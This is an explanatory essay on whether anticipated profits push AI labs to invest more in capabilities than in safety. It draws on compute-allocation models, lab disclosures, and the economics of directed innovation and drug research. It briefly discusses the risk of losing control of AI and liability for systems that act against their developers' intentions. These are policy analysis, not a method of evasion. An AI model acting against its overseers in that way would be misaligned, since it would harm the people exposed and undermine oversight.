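# Anticipated profits and the balance between AI capabilities and AI safety investment

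## What the question asks and what counts as safety investment

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) divide their money, staff and computing power between making AI systems more capable and making them safe. Economists have studied how expected profit influences which inventions companies pursue in medicine, energy and other industries. If it has the same influence in AI, the prospect of very large earnings could lead companies to devote a larger share of these resources to capabilities. That share could grow further as a company nears an event that would make those earnings much larger. Most people whom an unsafe system might hurt have no say in the company's budget.

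A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease, 2026), a discussion paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), defines frontier AI as the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. A lab can therefore fall behind the frontier without its models getting any worse.

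Compute is the computing power that labs use to train, study and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

Labs have three main uses for compute. They serve customers by running finished models that answer questions, write code and do other paid work. They do capabilities research, training stronger models and testing better methods. They also do safety research, which aims to make the models less likely to cause harm. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) writes the three shares as x + s + i = 1, where x is capabilities research, s is safety research and i is serving customers. Gan's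 baseline scenario assumes shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent respectively. Because the shares sum to 1, each extra point for safety has to come from customers or capabilities research.

How hard that trade-off is depends on how easily a lab can move chips between uses. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic described its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and said that demand for compute had historically exceeded capacity. It also warned that it might end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its later needs. So the uses compete directly from week to week, but over several years some chips may be harder to redirect.

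### Capabilities, safety and assurance

Capabilities investment is the money, staff and compute a company devotes to making AI systems do more, or work faster or more cheaply. Safety investment is what it devotes to reducing the harm AI systems cause, and covers research, testing and safeguards, such as software that screens users' requests for signs of misuse.

Assurance is the part of safety investment that gives outsiders evidence that a system is safe. When a lab fixes a dangerous flaw, its model becomes safer, but outsiders can't confirm this until somebody tests the model and reports the result. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) announces a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations. They would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and would verify safety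 practices and report incidents. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that third-party auditors check the reports. Such an audit gives useful evidence about a company's conduct, but doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

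The line between capabilities and safety is blurred because a lot of work improves both. For example, developers train models to follow instructions using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones people prefer. Gertz and Kilcrease, writing for CNAS, describe this as a way of aligning models with what users want. A model that understands its instructions is less likely to do damage by misreading them. It is also a better product, since few customers would pay for an assistant that ignores half of a request.

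Coding tools are another example. In *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) point out that firms competing on tasks such as code-writing assistance may produce more controllable AI, even if their profit motive has nothing to do with safety.

How an analyst classifies this overlapping work can decide the answer. Suppose a lab spends $80 million on work that only improves capabilities, $5 million on work that only improves safety and $15 million on work that does both. Safety's share is 5 percent on a narrow count, which leaves out the overlapping work, and 20 percent on a broad count, which includes it. Suppose hopes of profit then lead the lab to double the overlapping work to $30 million and change nothing else. Two analysts with the same accounts could now report opposite trends, because the narrow share falls to about 4 percent while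 the broad share rises to about 30 percent.

People who want to slow AI development have tried to write a rule for such cases because they need one to limit the compute that goes to capabilities. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any compute with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps safety, but concede that a precise definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does as capabilities. They reject it partly because it would leave companies unable to use their remaining compute on safety. Their narrower definition still errs on the side of calling work capabilities, because they expect companies to relabel activities to escape a limit.

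That bias suits a regulator who fears evasion, but it can mislead someone asking whether labs neglect safety, because it leaves instruction-following and similar work out of the safety total and so makes safety investment look smaller. The narrow count is still useful for studying the effect of profit. Labs have a commercial reason to do overlapping work anyway, because it brings in sales, so any neglect that profit causes should appear most clearly in the safety work that nobody pays for.

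Safeguards raise a similar difficulty, because software that screens customers' requests runs alongside the paid service but is meant to prevent harm. Dean and Larsen give safeguards a separate category. In their made-up example of a disclosure, safeguards take 4 percent of compute and research with minimal capabilities effects takes another 4 percent. Counting only the research would miss half of the combined total.

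Compute is also just one of the resources in the definition. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company cautioned that this figure does not directly measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same disclosure. The point is reasonable, but it also suits a company that has reported a low figure. Staff counts and budgets would help to measure the total effort.

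### What it means for capabilities to run ahead

To say that profit pushes capabilities investment ahead of safety investment can mean that safety spending falls in absolute terms, that it falls as a share of the total, or that it grows too slowly for the risk. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false. An invented lab shows how:

| | First year | Second year |
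|---|---|---|
| Capabilities investment | $9 billion | $38 billion |
| Safety investment | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Safety share of the total | 10% | 5% |

Safety investment has doubled while its share of the total has halved, so it is true that the share fell but false that the amount did. The share falls whenever capabilities investment grows by a larger percentage than safety investment.

This matters a great deal in an industry growing as fast as AI. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so a constant 5 percent share provides twice as much safety compute after half a year. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a lab that starts a year late can follow the same research path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half, because its total compute has quadrupled by then. A lab could likewise cut safety's share by three quarters over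 a year and still use as much compute on safety as before. Safety compute in a lab growing this fast would therefore fall in absolute terms only if its share were cut drastically, so the absence of a fall is weak reassurance.

Safety's share also depends on whether it is measured against all compute or only research compute. In Gan's baseline, safety takes 5 percent of all compute but about 9 percent of research compute, because customers use 45 percent of the total. If a lab cut both kinds of research by the same proportion to give customers more compute, safety's share of all compute would fall, but its share of research compute would stay the same.

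Whether safety investment keeps up with the risk is harder to judge than either of these, because it can't be judged from budget figures alone. If holding the invented lab's risk steady required $1 billion of safety investment in the first year and $4 billion in the second, the lab ended up $2 billion short. If it required only $1.5 billion in the second year, the lab spent enough despite the falling share. Bengio and colleagues (2024), whom Gan cites, propose a fixed standard under which at least a third of AI research and development budgets would go to safety and ethical use.

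Gan instead models the risk of losing control of AI, which rises with capability, while safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk. In a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety, with more of it moved early on, cuts the chance to 51 percent. In a scenario that starts at 25 percent, the chance drops to 14 percent. The starting percentages are judgements that Gan puts into the model, so the results cannot establish how dangerous AI is. They do show that judging whether safety investment is adequate requires an estimate of the risk, an estimate of how much safety work reduces it, and a view of how much risk is acceptable.

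All of these claims describe what happens to safety investment, but the question is also about why it happens. A lab's safety share might fall because its safety researchers have run out of useful ways to use compute, or because training has become more expensive. Expected profit is responsible only to the extent that the lab would have divided its resources differently if it had expected less profit.

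### Commercial thresholds

A commercial threshold is a level of capability, or a financial event, at which expected profits rise sharply. Companies can hire staff or order chips in anticipation of one, so it may affect how they divide resources between capabilities and safety well before they reach it.

One kind is a jump in revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported from the company's filing that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. It had also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term compute. Its commitments make sense only if it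 expects to earn far more in future.

A stock market listing is another. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list its shares, offering 980 million of them at $83 each, or about $81 billion. By the close of trading the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A listing brings in capital, though it does not make a product more profitable. It also gives owners and employees an immediate stake in what investors expect, because today's share price reflects hopes about distant profits.

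The remaining kind is AI that automates AI research. A lab whose models can do much of its research could improve its products faster than rivals, and perhaps more cheaply. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that by August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude "led" about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work. The figure had been below 1 percent in February, according to IT之家. Leading a task means completing most of it from high-level instructions while people supervise. Claude models did the rating, which is a reason to treat the exact percentage with some care.

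Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities, defines a marker for this kind of automation. Anthropic meets it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the speed-up plausibly comes from AI and not from extra compute. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this marker. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from an outside investigation by METR, where she works, that the company had apparently already met it.

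The marker belongs to a safety policy, but the same event also has obvious commercial value. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets automated research as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and interprets the company as claiming that it will lose to its rivals without such research. If that reading is right, a lab most needs its safety research at a time when capabilities research promises the most money.

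### Private and social returns

A private return is what an investment earns for the company that makes it. A social return is what the investment is worth to everyone, including the company. The difference between them is an externality, a harm or benefit to people other than those who decide. Bryan and Teodoridis use the standard example of a factory that pollutes a river. The pollution harms people downstream, and a tax on it can make the factory's owners take that harm into account.

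Suppose a lab could build a better monitoring system for $10 million. The system would save the lab $6 million from lost customers and lawsuits, and spare other people $30 million in harm. Building it would lose the lab $4 million, but society as a whole would gain $26 million. A company guided by profit alone would turn the project down, even if its managers fully understood the danger. Bryan and Teodoridis describe a similar argument by the economist Daron Acemoglu, that firms will give too little weight to AI's risks to society because those risks don't directly affect their profit.

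Law and corporate structure can narrow the gap. In the CNAS paper, Gertz and Kilcrease recommend clearer legal liability, so that the companies responsible bear the costs of misuse and of systems that act against their developers' intentions. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, acknowledges a duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct. That duty permits managers to approve the monitoring system in the example, but it does not fix how much weight they must give to the $30 million.

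Some externalities, however, are reasons for more capabilities research. Inventors rarely capture the full value of their discoveries, because others copy them or build on them, so Bryan and Teodoridis argue that markets usually provide too little incentive to innovate. A new AI method may bring large benefits to people who never pay the lab for it, but it may also expose them to harm for which the lab never compensates them. Whether companies invest too much in capabilities overall depends on which effect is larger, and a regulator who discourages research to reduce the harm may also reduce the benefits.

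## How expected profit steers the direction of research

Higher expected profits can change what companies research as well as how much research they do. Economists use the term induced innovation for the idea that prices and profits influence both. The British economist John Hicks put forward an early version in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), arguing that when one input to production becomes more expensive relative to the others, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If wages rise faster than the price of machinery, for example, inventors should produce more labour-saving machines.

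Later economists, among them W. E. G. Salter, objected that a firm wants to save any cost, not only the cost of an input that has become expensive. If one invention would save a factory $5 million a year in wages and another would save it $5 million a year in energy, its owners would gain equally from either, even if wages had just doubled. They would prefer labour-saving research only if the same research budget could save more in wages than in energy, and Hicks did not explain why it would.

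### The market-size effect and the price effect

Daron Acemoglu's theory of directed technical change answers the objection by looking at the people who sell inventions instead of the firms that use them. *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?* (Acemoglu 1998) describes an economy where skilled and unskilled workers use different machines and profit-seeking researchers choose which machines to improve. The researchers care how much customers will pay and how many customers there are, so they don't need to care which cost those customers save. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) extends the reasoning to any two inputs.

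The result follows in a few steps. Let H be the number of skilled workers and L the number of unskilled workers. Each group makes its own good, and the two goods sell at prices pH and pL. An inventor who holds a monopoly on a new machine for skilled workers earns a profit proportional to pH^(1/β) × H, where β is labour's share of the income from making the good. The same expression with pL and L gives the profit on a machine for unskilled workers. Dividing one by the other shows which machine is the better prospect:

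profit ratio = (pH/pL)^(1/β) × (H/L)

The price term represents the price effect. When the goods that skilled workers make sell for more, the firms that employ them buy more machines, so inventors gain from designing machines for whoever makes the expensive good. The term H/L represents the market-size effect, which is that an inventor sells more machines when more workers can use them.

The two effects usually pull in opposite directions. If the number of skilled workers grows, the market for their machines grows too, but they also produce more, which lowers the price of what they make. How far the price falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It measures how readily users replace one input with the other: if the relative price of an input rises by 1 percent, its relative use falls by σ percent. Let NH and NL be the levels of technology available to the two groups, and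 suppose that buyers give the two goods equal weight. The price term then equals (NH × H / NL × L)^(−1/σ), which turns the profit ratio into:

profit ratio = (NH/NL)^(−1/σ) × (H/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

Researchers keep moving towards the more profitable field until a dollar of research earns the same in both. If a dollar buys η times as many new machines for skilled workers as for unskilled ones, they stop moving when η times the profit ratio equals 1. Rearranging gives the long-run relative level of the two technologies:

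NH/NL = η^σ × (H/L)^(σ−1)

In this formula, the elasticity of substitution, σ, determines whether research favours the abundant input or the scarce one. Suppose there are twice as many skilled workers as unskilled ones and research is equally productive in both fields, so η is 1. If σ is 2, technology for skilled workers ends up twice as advanced as technology for unskilled workers, because the larger market outweighs the lower price. If σ is 0.5, it ends up only about 0.7 times as advanced, because users need both inputs and will pay a lot for the scarce one. If σ is exactly 1, the two effects cancel. Research therefore favours a scarce and expensive input, as Hicks predicted, but only when users can't easily do without it.

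Acemoglu used the theory to explain why American college graduates' wages first fell and then rose relative to other workers' wages. Many more people finished college in the 1970s, which at first lowered the premium that employers paid for a degree. It also enlarged the market for technology that graduates use. As researchers developed more of this technology, demand for graduates recovered. According to the theory, the premium can end up higher than it started only if σ in the formula is greater than 2.

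The same reasoning applies to AI if customers want both capabilities and safety. Suppose hospitals refuse to use a medical model, however capable, until it is safe enough. Each gain in capability raises what they would pay for better safety, so research should move towards safety. If hospitals instead accept a more capable model in place of a safer one, the larger market for capabilities should draw research away from safety. But the price effect works only through what customers pay. Safety can be very scarce for people who might be harmed but buy nothing from the lab, and their need gives inventors no extra profit.

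### An illustration with two fields

A simpler model shows how a lab might respond when capabilities become more valuable. Its numbers are hypothetical. Suppose spending x million dollars in a field earns the lab V × √x million dollars, where V is the field's commercial value. Because of the square root, the lab has to spend four times as much to double its earnings.

The lab's profit from spending x on the field is V√x − x. It keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, which happens when V/(2√x) = 1, so it spends x = (V/2)². If V is 40 for capabilities and 10 for safety, the lab spends $400 million on capabilities and $25 million on safety. The table shows what happens when V for capabilities rises to 160.

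| | Value of capabilities | Value of safety | Capabilities spending ($ million) | Safety spending ($ million) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 10 | 400 | 25 | 5.9% |
| Only capabilities gain value | 160 | 10 | 6,400 | 25 | 0.4% |
| The same, with a total budget of $425 million | 160 | 10 | 423.3 | 1.7 | 0.4% |
| Safety doubles in value | 160 | 20 | 6,400 | 100 | 1.5% |
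| Safety gains value in step | 160 | 40 | 6,400 | 400 | 5.9% |

If capabilities alone gain value and the lab can raise as much money as it wants, it still spends $25 million on safety, because safety research is as profitable as before. Safety's share of spending falls sharply only because capabilities spending has grown sixteenfold.

If the budget can't grow, the lab has to take money from safety. It divides the $425 million so that the last dollar earns the same in both fields, which means spending 256 times as much on capabilities as on safety and cutting safety to under $2 million. The last dollar in either field now earns about $3.90, so the lab has a strong reason to raise more money or find more compute. Once it does, safety spending can recover to $25 million, but its share stays at 0.4 percent. In this model, the relative value of the two fields determines safety's share, whatever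 the size of the budget.

Safety's share of spending doesn't fall if safety gains value in step with capabilities. This could happen if a lab with more revenue also has more to lose from an accident that drives customers away. If safety only doubles in value, the lab spends four times as much on it, but the share still falls to 1.5 percent. Predicting the share therefore requires estimating how both values change, not just forecasting revenue from capabilities.

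The sizes of these changes depend on the assumption that earnings grow with the square root of spending. If returns diminished faster, so that earnings grew with the fourth root, a fourfold rise in value would multiply capabilities spending by about 6 instead of 16. Economists have measured how strongly medical research spending responds to expected sales. The model also treats capabilities and safety as separate, although some work serves both. A lab that valued such work more would raise some of its safety spending as a side effect.

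### Why a field that is ahead tends to stay ahead

Past research also affects which inventions are profitable now. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can use either a dirty input, such as coal power, or a clean one. Researchers choose which field's existing technology to improve. A 10 percent improvement to an advanced technology adds more output than the same improvement to a primitive one, so the more advanced field offers a larger reward.

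As the more advanced field's input becomes plentiful, its price falls, which makes research in that field less profitable. When buyers can easily replace one input with the other, this price effect is too weak to offset the field's lead. Research then keeps going to the dirty field, which pulls further ahead and makes clean research even less attractive. Economists call this path dependence. If buyers needed both inputs in roughly fixed proportions, research would go to the field that had fallen behind.

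A temporary policy can reverse the process. Suppose the dirty technology is twice as advanced as the clean one, an inventor's reward is proportional to how advanced her field is, and a year of research improves a field by 10 percent. A subsidy that more than doubles the reward for clean research moves researchers to the clean technology, which overtakes the dirty one after about eight years. The government can then end the subsidy, because clean research now offers the larger reward without it.

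Waiting makes this harder. If the government in the example acts ten years later, the dirty technology is more than five times as advanced as the clean one. The subsidy then has to start more than twice as large, and the clean field needs about eighteen years to catch up instead of eight. Acemoglu and colleagues likewise found that delay leads to a longer transition with slow growth, since researchers spend the transition improving the clean technology while it is still the less advanced of the two.

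They also found that the best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies. The tax discourages pollution today, while the subsidy changes what researchers work on. A government that relied on the tax alone would have to set it very high to do both jobs. In their model, a temporary policy is enough only when clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes. Otherwise, growth in clean production also raises demand for the dirty input, and the government has to keep intervening.

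In nuclear power, one reactor design took the lead almost by accident. Gans (2024) recounts in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* that heavy-water reactors at first cost less to run than light-water reactors and were probably safer. (Joshua Gans is a different economist from Gan, who modelled how labs divide their compute.) But nuclear submarines used light-water reactors, which led private companies to develop them for power stations too. Light-water reactors kept improving while other designs lagged, and they became the standard outside Canada.

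In Gans's model, a technology's lead can attract research even though users can switch freely, scientists can change fields at no cost, and everybody may use last period's inventions. If only one technology has advanced and scientists are split equally between the two, those working on the leader expect 2 to 2.5 times as much income as those working on the other, so scientists move towards the leader. They expect more because a further advance in the leading technology would appeal to most users, while an advance in the other would at best bring it level.

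This kind of path dependence applies better to a choice between rival AI designs than to the split between capabilities and safety. Clean and dirty power do the same job, and so would two rival AI designs, even if one were easier to control. If companies had already put years of research into the design that was harder to control, the other might never catch up without help, even if it could have been just as useful. Safeguards and testing don't replace a model's capabilities, so a lead in capabilities doesn't by itself make safeguards and testing less worth buying.

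### Choosing the wrong direction without harming outsiders

Markets can steer researchers toward the wrong work even without obvious causes such as pollution or dangerous AI. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) assumed that inventors receive the full social value of whatever they invent, and found that too many researchers would still crowd into the most rewarding fields.

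A variant of their simplest example shows why. Two researchers choose between a major problem worth 3 and a minor one worth 1.5. A researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, while two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. Society does better if they split up, because the expected value of their discoveries is then 3/8 × 4.5, or about 1.69, compared with 1/2 × 3, or 1.5, if they both work on the major problem.

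But suppose one researcher is already working on the major problem. If a second researcher joins, each is equally likely to win, so she can expect to earn 0.75. She would expect only about 0.56 from the minor problem, so she joins. This raises the chance of success by only 1/8, which is worth 0.375. The other half of her expected income comes from the first researcher, whose expected income falls from 1.125 to 0.75. Researchers respond to the average return in a field, but society gains only the marginal return, which is what one more researcher adds.

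Timing makes crowding around the best problems worse. Society loses little by leaving some of them until later, since a good problem that nobody solves this year is still there next year, but an individual researcher gets little benefit from waiting because someone else will probably solve it first. When someone does, everyone else working on it has to move to a new problem and learn their way around it, and the more crowded the field, the more people have to move.

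Hopenhayn and Squintani calculated that, if researchers cannot move between problems, the best allocation could produce up to about 20 percent more value than the market. They argued that losses could be far greater if researchers can move. In one long-run version of their model, crowding and the cost of moving waste so much that total research is worth no more than if everyone worked on the least valuable problem anyone attempts. Because these calculations use assumed distributions of problems, they show how large the distortion could be but do not measure it in any industry.

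If researchers can't move between problems, the distortion arises only where crowding worsens as a field fills up. Under the square-root rule in the two-field illustration, the average return is twice the marginal return whatever the field's size, so researchers who followed average returns would divide themselves as society would want. In practice, though, a problem can be solved only once, so at some point extra researchers must add very little. If researchers can move, the most rewarding fields attract too many of them even when crowding is equally bad in every field, because each researcher still ignores the value of leaving good problems for later.

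Stronger patents can't fix this crowding, because a patent rewards whoever solves a problem but gives nobody control over how many people work on it. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggested subsidizing less profitable lines of research, and a government could fund the subsidies with a levy on patent profits. If capabilities research is the crowded field in AI, their argument gives a reason to shift some researchers elsewhere even if AI harmed no one. It doesn't establish that those researchers should move to safety, since other neglected research might be worth more.

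Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, identified two other distortions. Firms race towards easy inventions of lower value to finish before their rivals. They also choose some difficult inventions because they can keep a larger share of the value, even when another invention would be worth more to society. These distortions can push in opposite directions, so firms can be too cautious in one field and too ambitious in another.

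Correcting distortions in the direction of research requires information that a government usually lacks. It would have to compare the inventions that firms pursue with better ones that nobody attempted, and reward firms accordingly. Patents and ordinary prizes reward only what inventors discover. According to an earlier version of the abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2017) reproduced, such policies may leave society worse off than no policy at all. A government that only makes inventions more profitable may therefore get more research but still too little of the right kind.

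*R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) shows how higher profits can worsen the direction of research. In its example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a drug treatment, which is easier to develop, is worth 6, but each is worth only half as much if the other already exists. Inventing the vaccine first gives a total of 13, and inventing the drug first gives 11. When the field becomes more lucrative, more firms enter, and each has a smaller chance of inventing whatever remains after the first discovery. Firms therefore have more reason to pursue the easier drug first. With so many firms at work, however, society would prefer them to start with the vaccine, because they could finish both fairly soon.

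They then used data on Covid-19 projects from the first half of 2020, before large government subsidies could dominate firms' decisions. They estimated that 74 percent more firms would have worked on vaccines under the socially best allocation. Most of that gap came from firms' inability to collect the full value of a vaccine. The rest, which would have remained even if firms had collected the full value, is the effect of racing. The estimate relies on a model of what firms would have done in other circumstances, but it is based on actual projects.

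A policy that makes innovation less profitable can improve its direction. *Research Races* (Llambias and Murphy, 2026) models competing researchers and finds that high patent fees encourage firms to concentrate on disruptive inventions. A small improvement may not earn enough to cover the fee, so firms keep developing an idea instead of patenting each minor step.

These distortions can add to the harm that inventions do to outsiders. *Distorted Innovation*, a paper by Acemoglu based on a January 2023 lecture, combines estimates of how research responds to incentives with rough figures for profit margins and external harm. The results suggest that the direction of research under market incentives could be substantially wrong in industrial automation, health care and energy. The estimates of harm are the least certain part of such a calculation, and for a new technology they may not exist.

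### When nobody yet knows the harm

In Gans's model, two technologies compete, and either may turn out to harm outsiders. People learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. For example, if half of all industries use one for a period without trouble, a 40 percent chance that it is harmful falls to 25 percent. Scientists and users ignore harm to others unless a government gives them a reason to consider it.

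Gans found that a government should sometimes move research toward a technology once its harm becomes clear. Suppose each advance in a technology adds benefits of 10, while the technology's harm stays at 15. After one advance, using it does more harm than good, but a second advance would raise the benefits to 20 and make the technology worth using.

The alternative may also be harmful, and it may not have advanced yet. With these numbers, a government that wanted the best expected outcome would put most scientists on the harmful leading technology if the chance that the alternative was equally harmful exceeded one in three, and on the alternative if the chance was lower. Spreading research across technologies protects society if one of them turns out to be harmful, but improving the leading technology can too.

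Gans compared four policies: a ban on research into a technology known to be harmful, a ban on its use, a tax equal to the known harm, and liability, which makes those responsible pay after harm occurs. The research ban did worst because it let people keep using the existing version, whose harm exceeded its benefits. A ban on use prevented this and also ended research into the technology, because nobody could sell the results.

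The tax did at least as well as the ban on use, because it allowed people to use the technology if a further advance made it worthwhile. But the government could tax only a technology known to be harmful. An untested rival went untaxed even if it was probably harmful too. This gave scientists too much reason to switch to the rival, so in some cases the best tax on the harmful technology was zero.

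Liability did at least as well as the tax, since companies that might have to pay later would take even suspected harm into account now. But a company can't pay more than it has. In the model, if a technology yields 10 and causes harm of 15, its users can pay for only 10 of the damage, so the penalty is still too small. An AI accident could cause damage far greater than the value of the company responsible, which would make the shortfall much larger. Gans also acknowledged that governments may find bans easier to impose than liability.

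The ranking changes if the harm exceeds the benefit of even two advances. Further research then can't make the technology worth using, and the case for a ban becomes stronger. The argument for improving a harmful technology also fails if the harm grows in proportion to its quality, because one that does more harm than good at one level of quality then does so at every level. Many worries about advanced AI are of this kind, because a system that can do more useful work may also be able to do more damage.

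The model's results also depend on its assumption that people learn about harm only through use. Gans considered what happens if research can reveal harm earlier. A government could then wait for the results before allowing a technology into use, and companies facing liability would make fewer mistakes about what to build and release. Research that detects harm would therefore be valuable even if it did not make the technology safer. A company would have a much stronger commercial reason to fund such research if it expected to pay for the damage.

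## How strongly research has followed market size in medicine

It is hard to test whether profit steers research, because good inventions create their own markets. A heart drug may sell well because it works, so high sales and heavy research can occur together even if the sales did not attract the research. Medicine offers a way around this because some drug markets grow for reasons unrelated to scientific progress, such as a large generation reaching middle age or a government beginning to pay for prescriptions. If research into those drugs then grows faster than research into others, the larger market is the likely cause.

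Drug companies can also aim their research at particular diseases, although the work sometimes leads to a drug for a different condition, as when research on high blood pressure and angina produced Viagra. Because regulators must approve every new drug, economists can count inventions from an official list. They usually report an elasticity, which here means the percentage rise in new drugs, or in research, when the market grows by 1 percent.

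### Drugs for an ageing generation

*Market Size in Innovation* (Acemoglu and Linn, 2004) uses the ageing of the American baby boom to study how market size affects drug research. Between 1970 and 2000, the share of national income going to people under 30 fell, while the share going to people aged 30 to 60 rose. Drugs for the young therefore became less commercially attractive relative to drugs for the middle-aged.

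The economists sorted prescription drugs into 33 categories. From a survey of about 28,000 Americans a year between 1996 and 1998, they worked out what share of its income each age group spent on each category. They then calculated a potential market for every five-year period:

potential market = sum over age groups of (share of income spent on the category × the group's total income)

Suppose people aged 30 to 60 spend 0.2 percent of their income on a category of drugs and everyone else spends 0.1 percent. If each group earns $2 trillion, the potential market is $6 billion. If the middle-aged group's income then rises to $3 trillion, the potential market grows to $8 billion. Because the spending shares stay fixed, only changes in population and income can affect the measure, so a breakthrough drug that everybody buys would not change it.

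Acemoglu and Linn compared these markets with drug approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Their list included 2,203 nongeneric drugs (drugs that were not copies of existing ones). Of these, 442 were new molecular entities, which contain an active ingredient not previously sold in the United States. They controlled for lasting differences between categories and for anything that affected all categories in the same period.

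A 1 percent increase in potential market size led to about 6 percent more drugs when generics are included, about 4 percent more nongeneric drugs, and 4 to 6 percent more new molecular entities.

These estimates changed between versions of the paper. The main estimate in the working paper, Acemoglu and Linn (2003), was 4 to 6 percent more new drugs, but it included generics, which involve little innovation. In a January 2004 draft, Acemoglu and Linn put the response at 7 to 10 percent for all drugs and about 5 percent for nongenerics. By publication, they had regrouped the drugs by disease and changed their statistical method, and they wrote only of "a large effect" in the abstract.

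Accounting for deaths from each disease, government research funding or earlier trends in approvals barely changed the published estimate. But giving small drug categories the same weight as large ones reduced the response of nongenerics from 3.8 to 1.8 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaving out antibiotics had a similar effect. The evidence is therefore stronger on the direction of the response than on its size.

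Companies also seem to have responded to changes in market size before they happened. The number of new molecular entities tracked market size five years later somewhat more closely than current market size, although the estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from first research to approval, so Acemoglu and Linn inferred that companies respond to expected market changes 10 to 20 years in advance. Demographic change is unusually easy to foresee, because everyone who will be 50 in 20 years is already 30.

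All of these estimates compare drug categories within the same period, so they measure how companies divide their research among diseases. When Acemoglu and Linn also included the growth of the whole market over time, the response fell to 0.22 percent for nongenerics and 0.41 percent for new molecular entities. Part of that drop reflects other changes over the three decades, but it still suggests that a growing market shifts research between diseases much more readily than it increases total research.

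### Why a later estimate is so much lower

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* that a market 10 percent larger brings only about 2.3 percent more new drugs, an elasticity of 0.23.

They used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 and counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a new active ingredient. For each type of disease, they estimated the lifetime revenue of a generation of new drugs, using the typical life cycle of similar drugs to fill in the years they could not observe. Since new drugs also create revenue, they used population, national income and deaths from disease to isolate the revenue that came from demand. When they assumed the same response for every disease, their estimates of the elasticity ranged from 0.03 to 0.32. The figure of 0.23 is the average when they let the response differ between diseases.

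The estimate by Dubois and colleagues implies that companies need about $2.5 billion in extra lifetime revenue to produce one more new drug. They checked this against industry costs. Developing a drug cost roughly $800 million to $1 billion, and making, distributing and marketing it took about half of its revenue. A new drug would then need $1.6 to $2 billion in revenue to break even, which is reasonably close to the $2.5 billion estimate.

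Much of the gap between the elasticities of 4 and 0.23 comes from different definitions of market size. Acemoglu and Linn measured a potential market that ignores changes in how many drugs each person uses. But drug use per person also rose in the categories that demographic change favoured, so actual use grew by about 4 percent for every 1 percent of growth in the potential market. If the number of new drugs also grew by 4 percent, the elasticity with respect to the actual market is about 1.

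Dubois and colleagues treat the figure of 4 as a response to revenue, and object that innovation would then have to become cheaper the more of it companies did. That objection is sound, but Acemoglu and Linn did not estimate a response to revenue. Their conversion is rough, with a margin of error from about 1 to 7 percent more use, and the new drugs may have caused some of the extra use.

An elasticity of 1 is still more than four times as large as 0.23. The definition of a new drug explains little of this gap, because Acemoglu and Linn found similar responses whether they counted all nongeneric drugs or only new molecular entities. Competition and rising costs are more promising explanations. Acemoglu and Linn's model assumes that the best drug takes the whole market until a better one replaces it, and that each dollar of research is as productive as the last. Under these assumptions, the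 number of new drugs increases roughly in proportion to sales.

Dubois and colleagues assume instead that several drugs share a market, as they usually do in practice, and that each new drug lowers prices. In the simplest version of their model, quadrupling potential demand only doubles the number of drugs. Companies may also have to spend more on each drug as they use up the easier discoveries. Their study covers countries where profit margins may be lower than in the United States, which could further reduce the response to market size.

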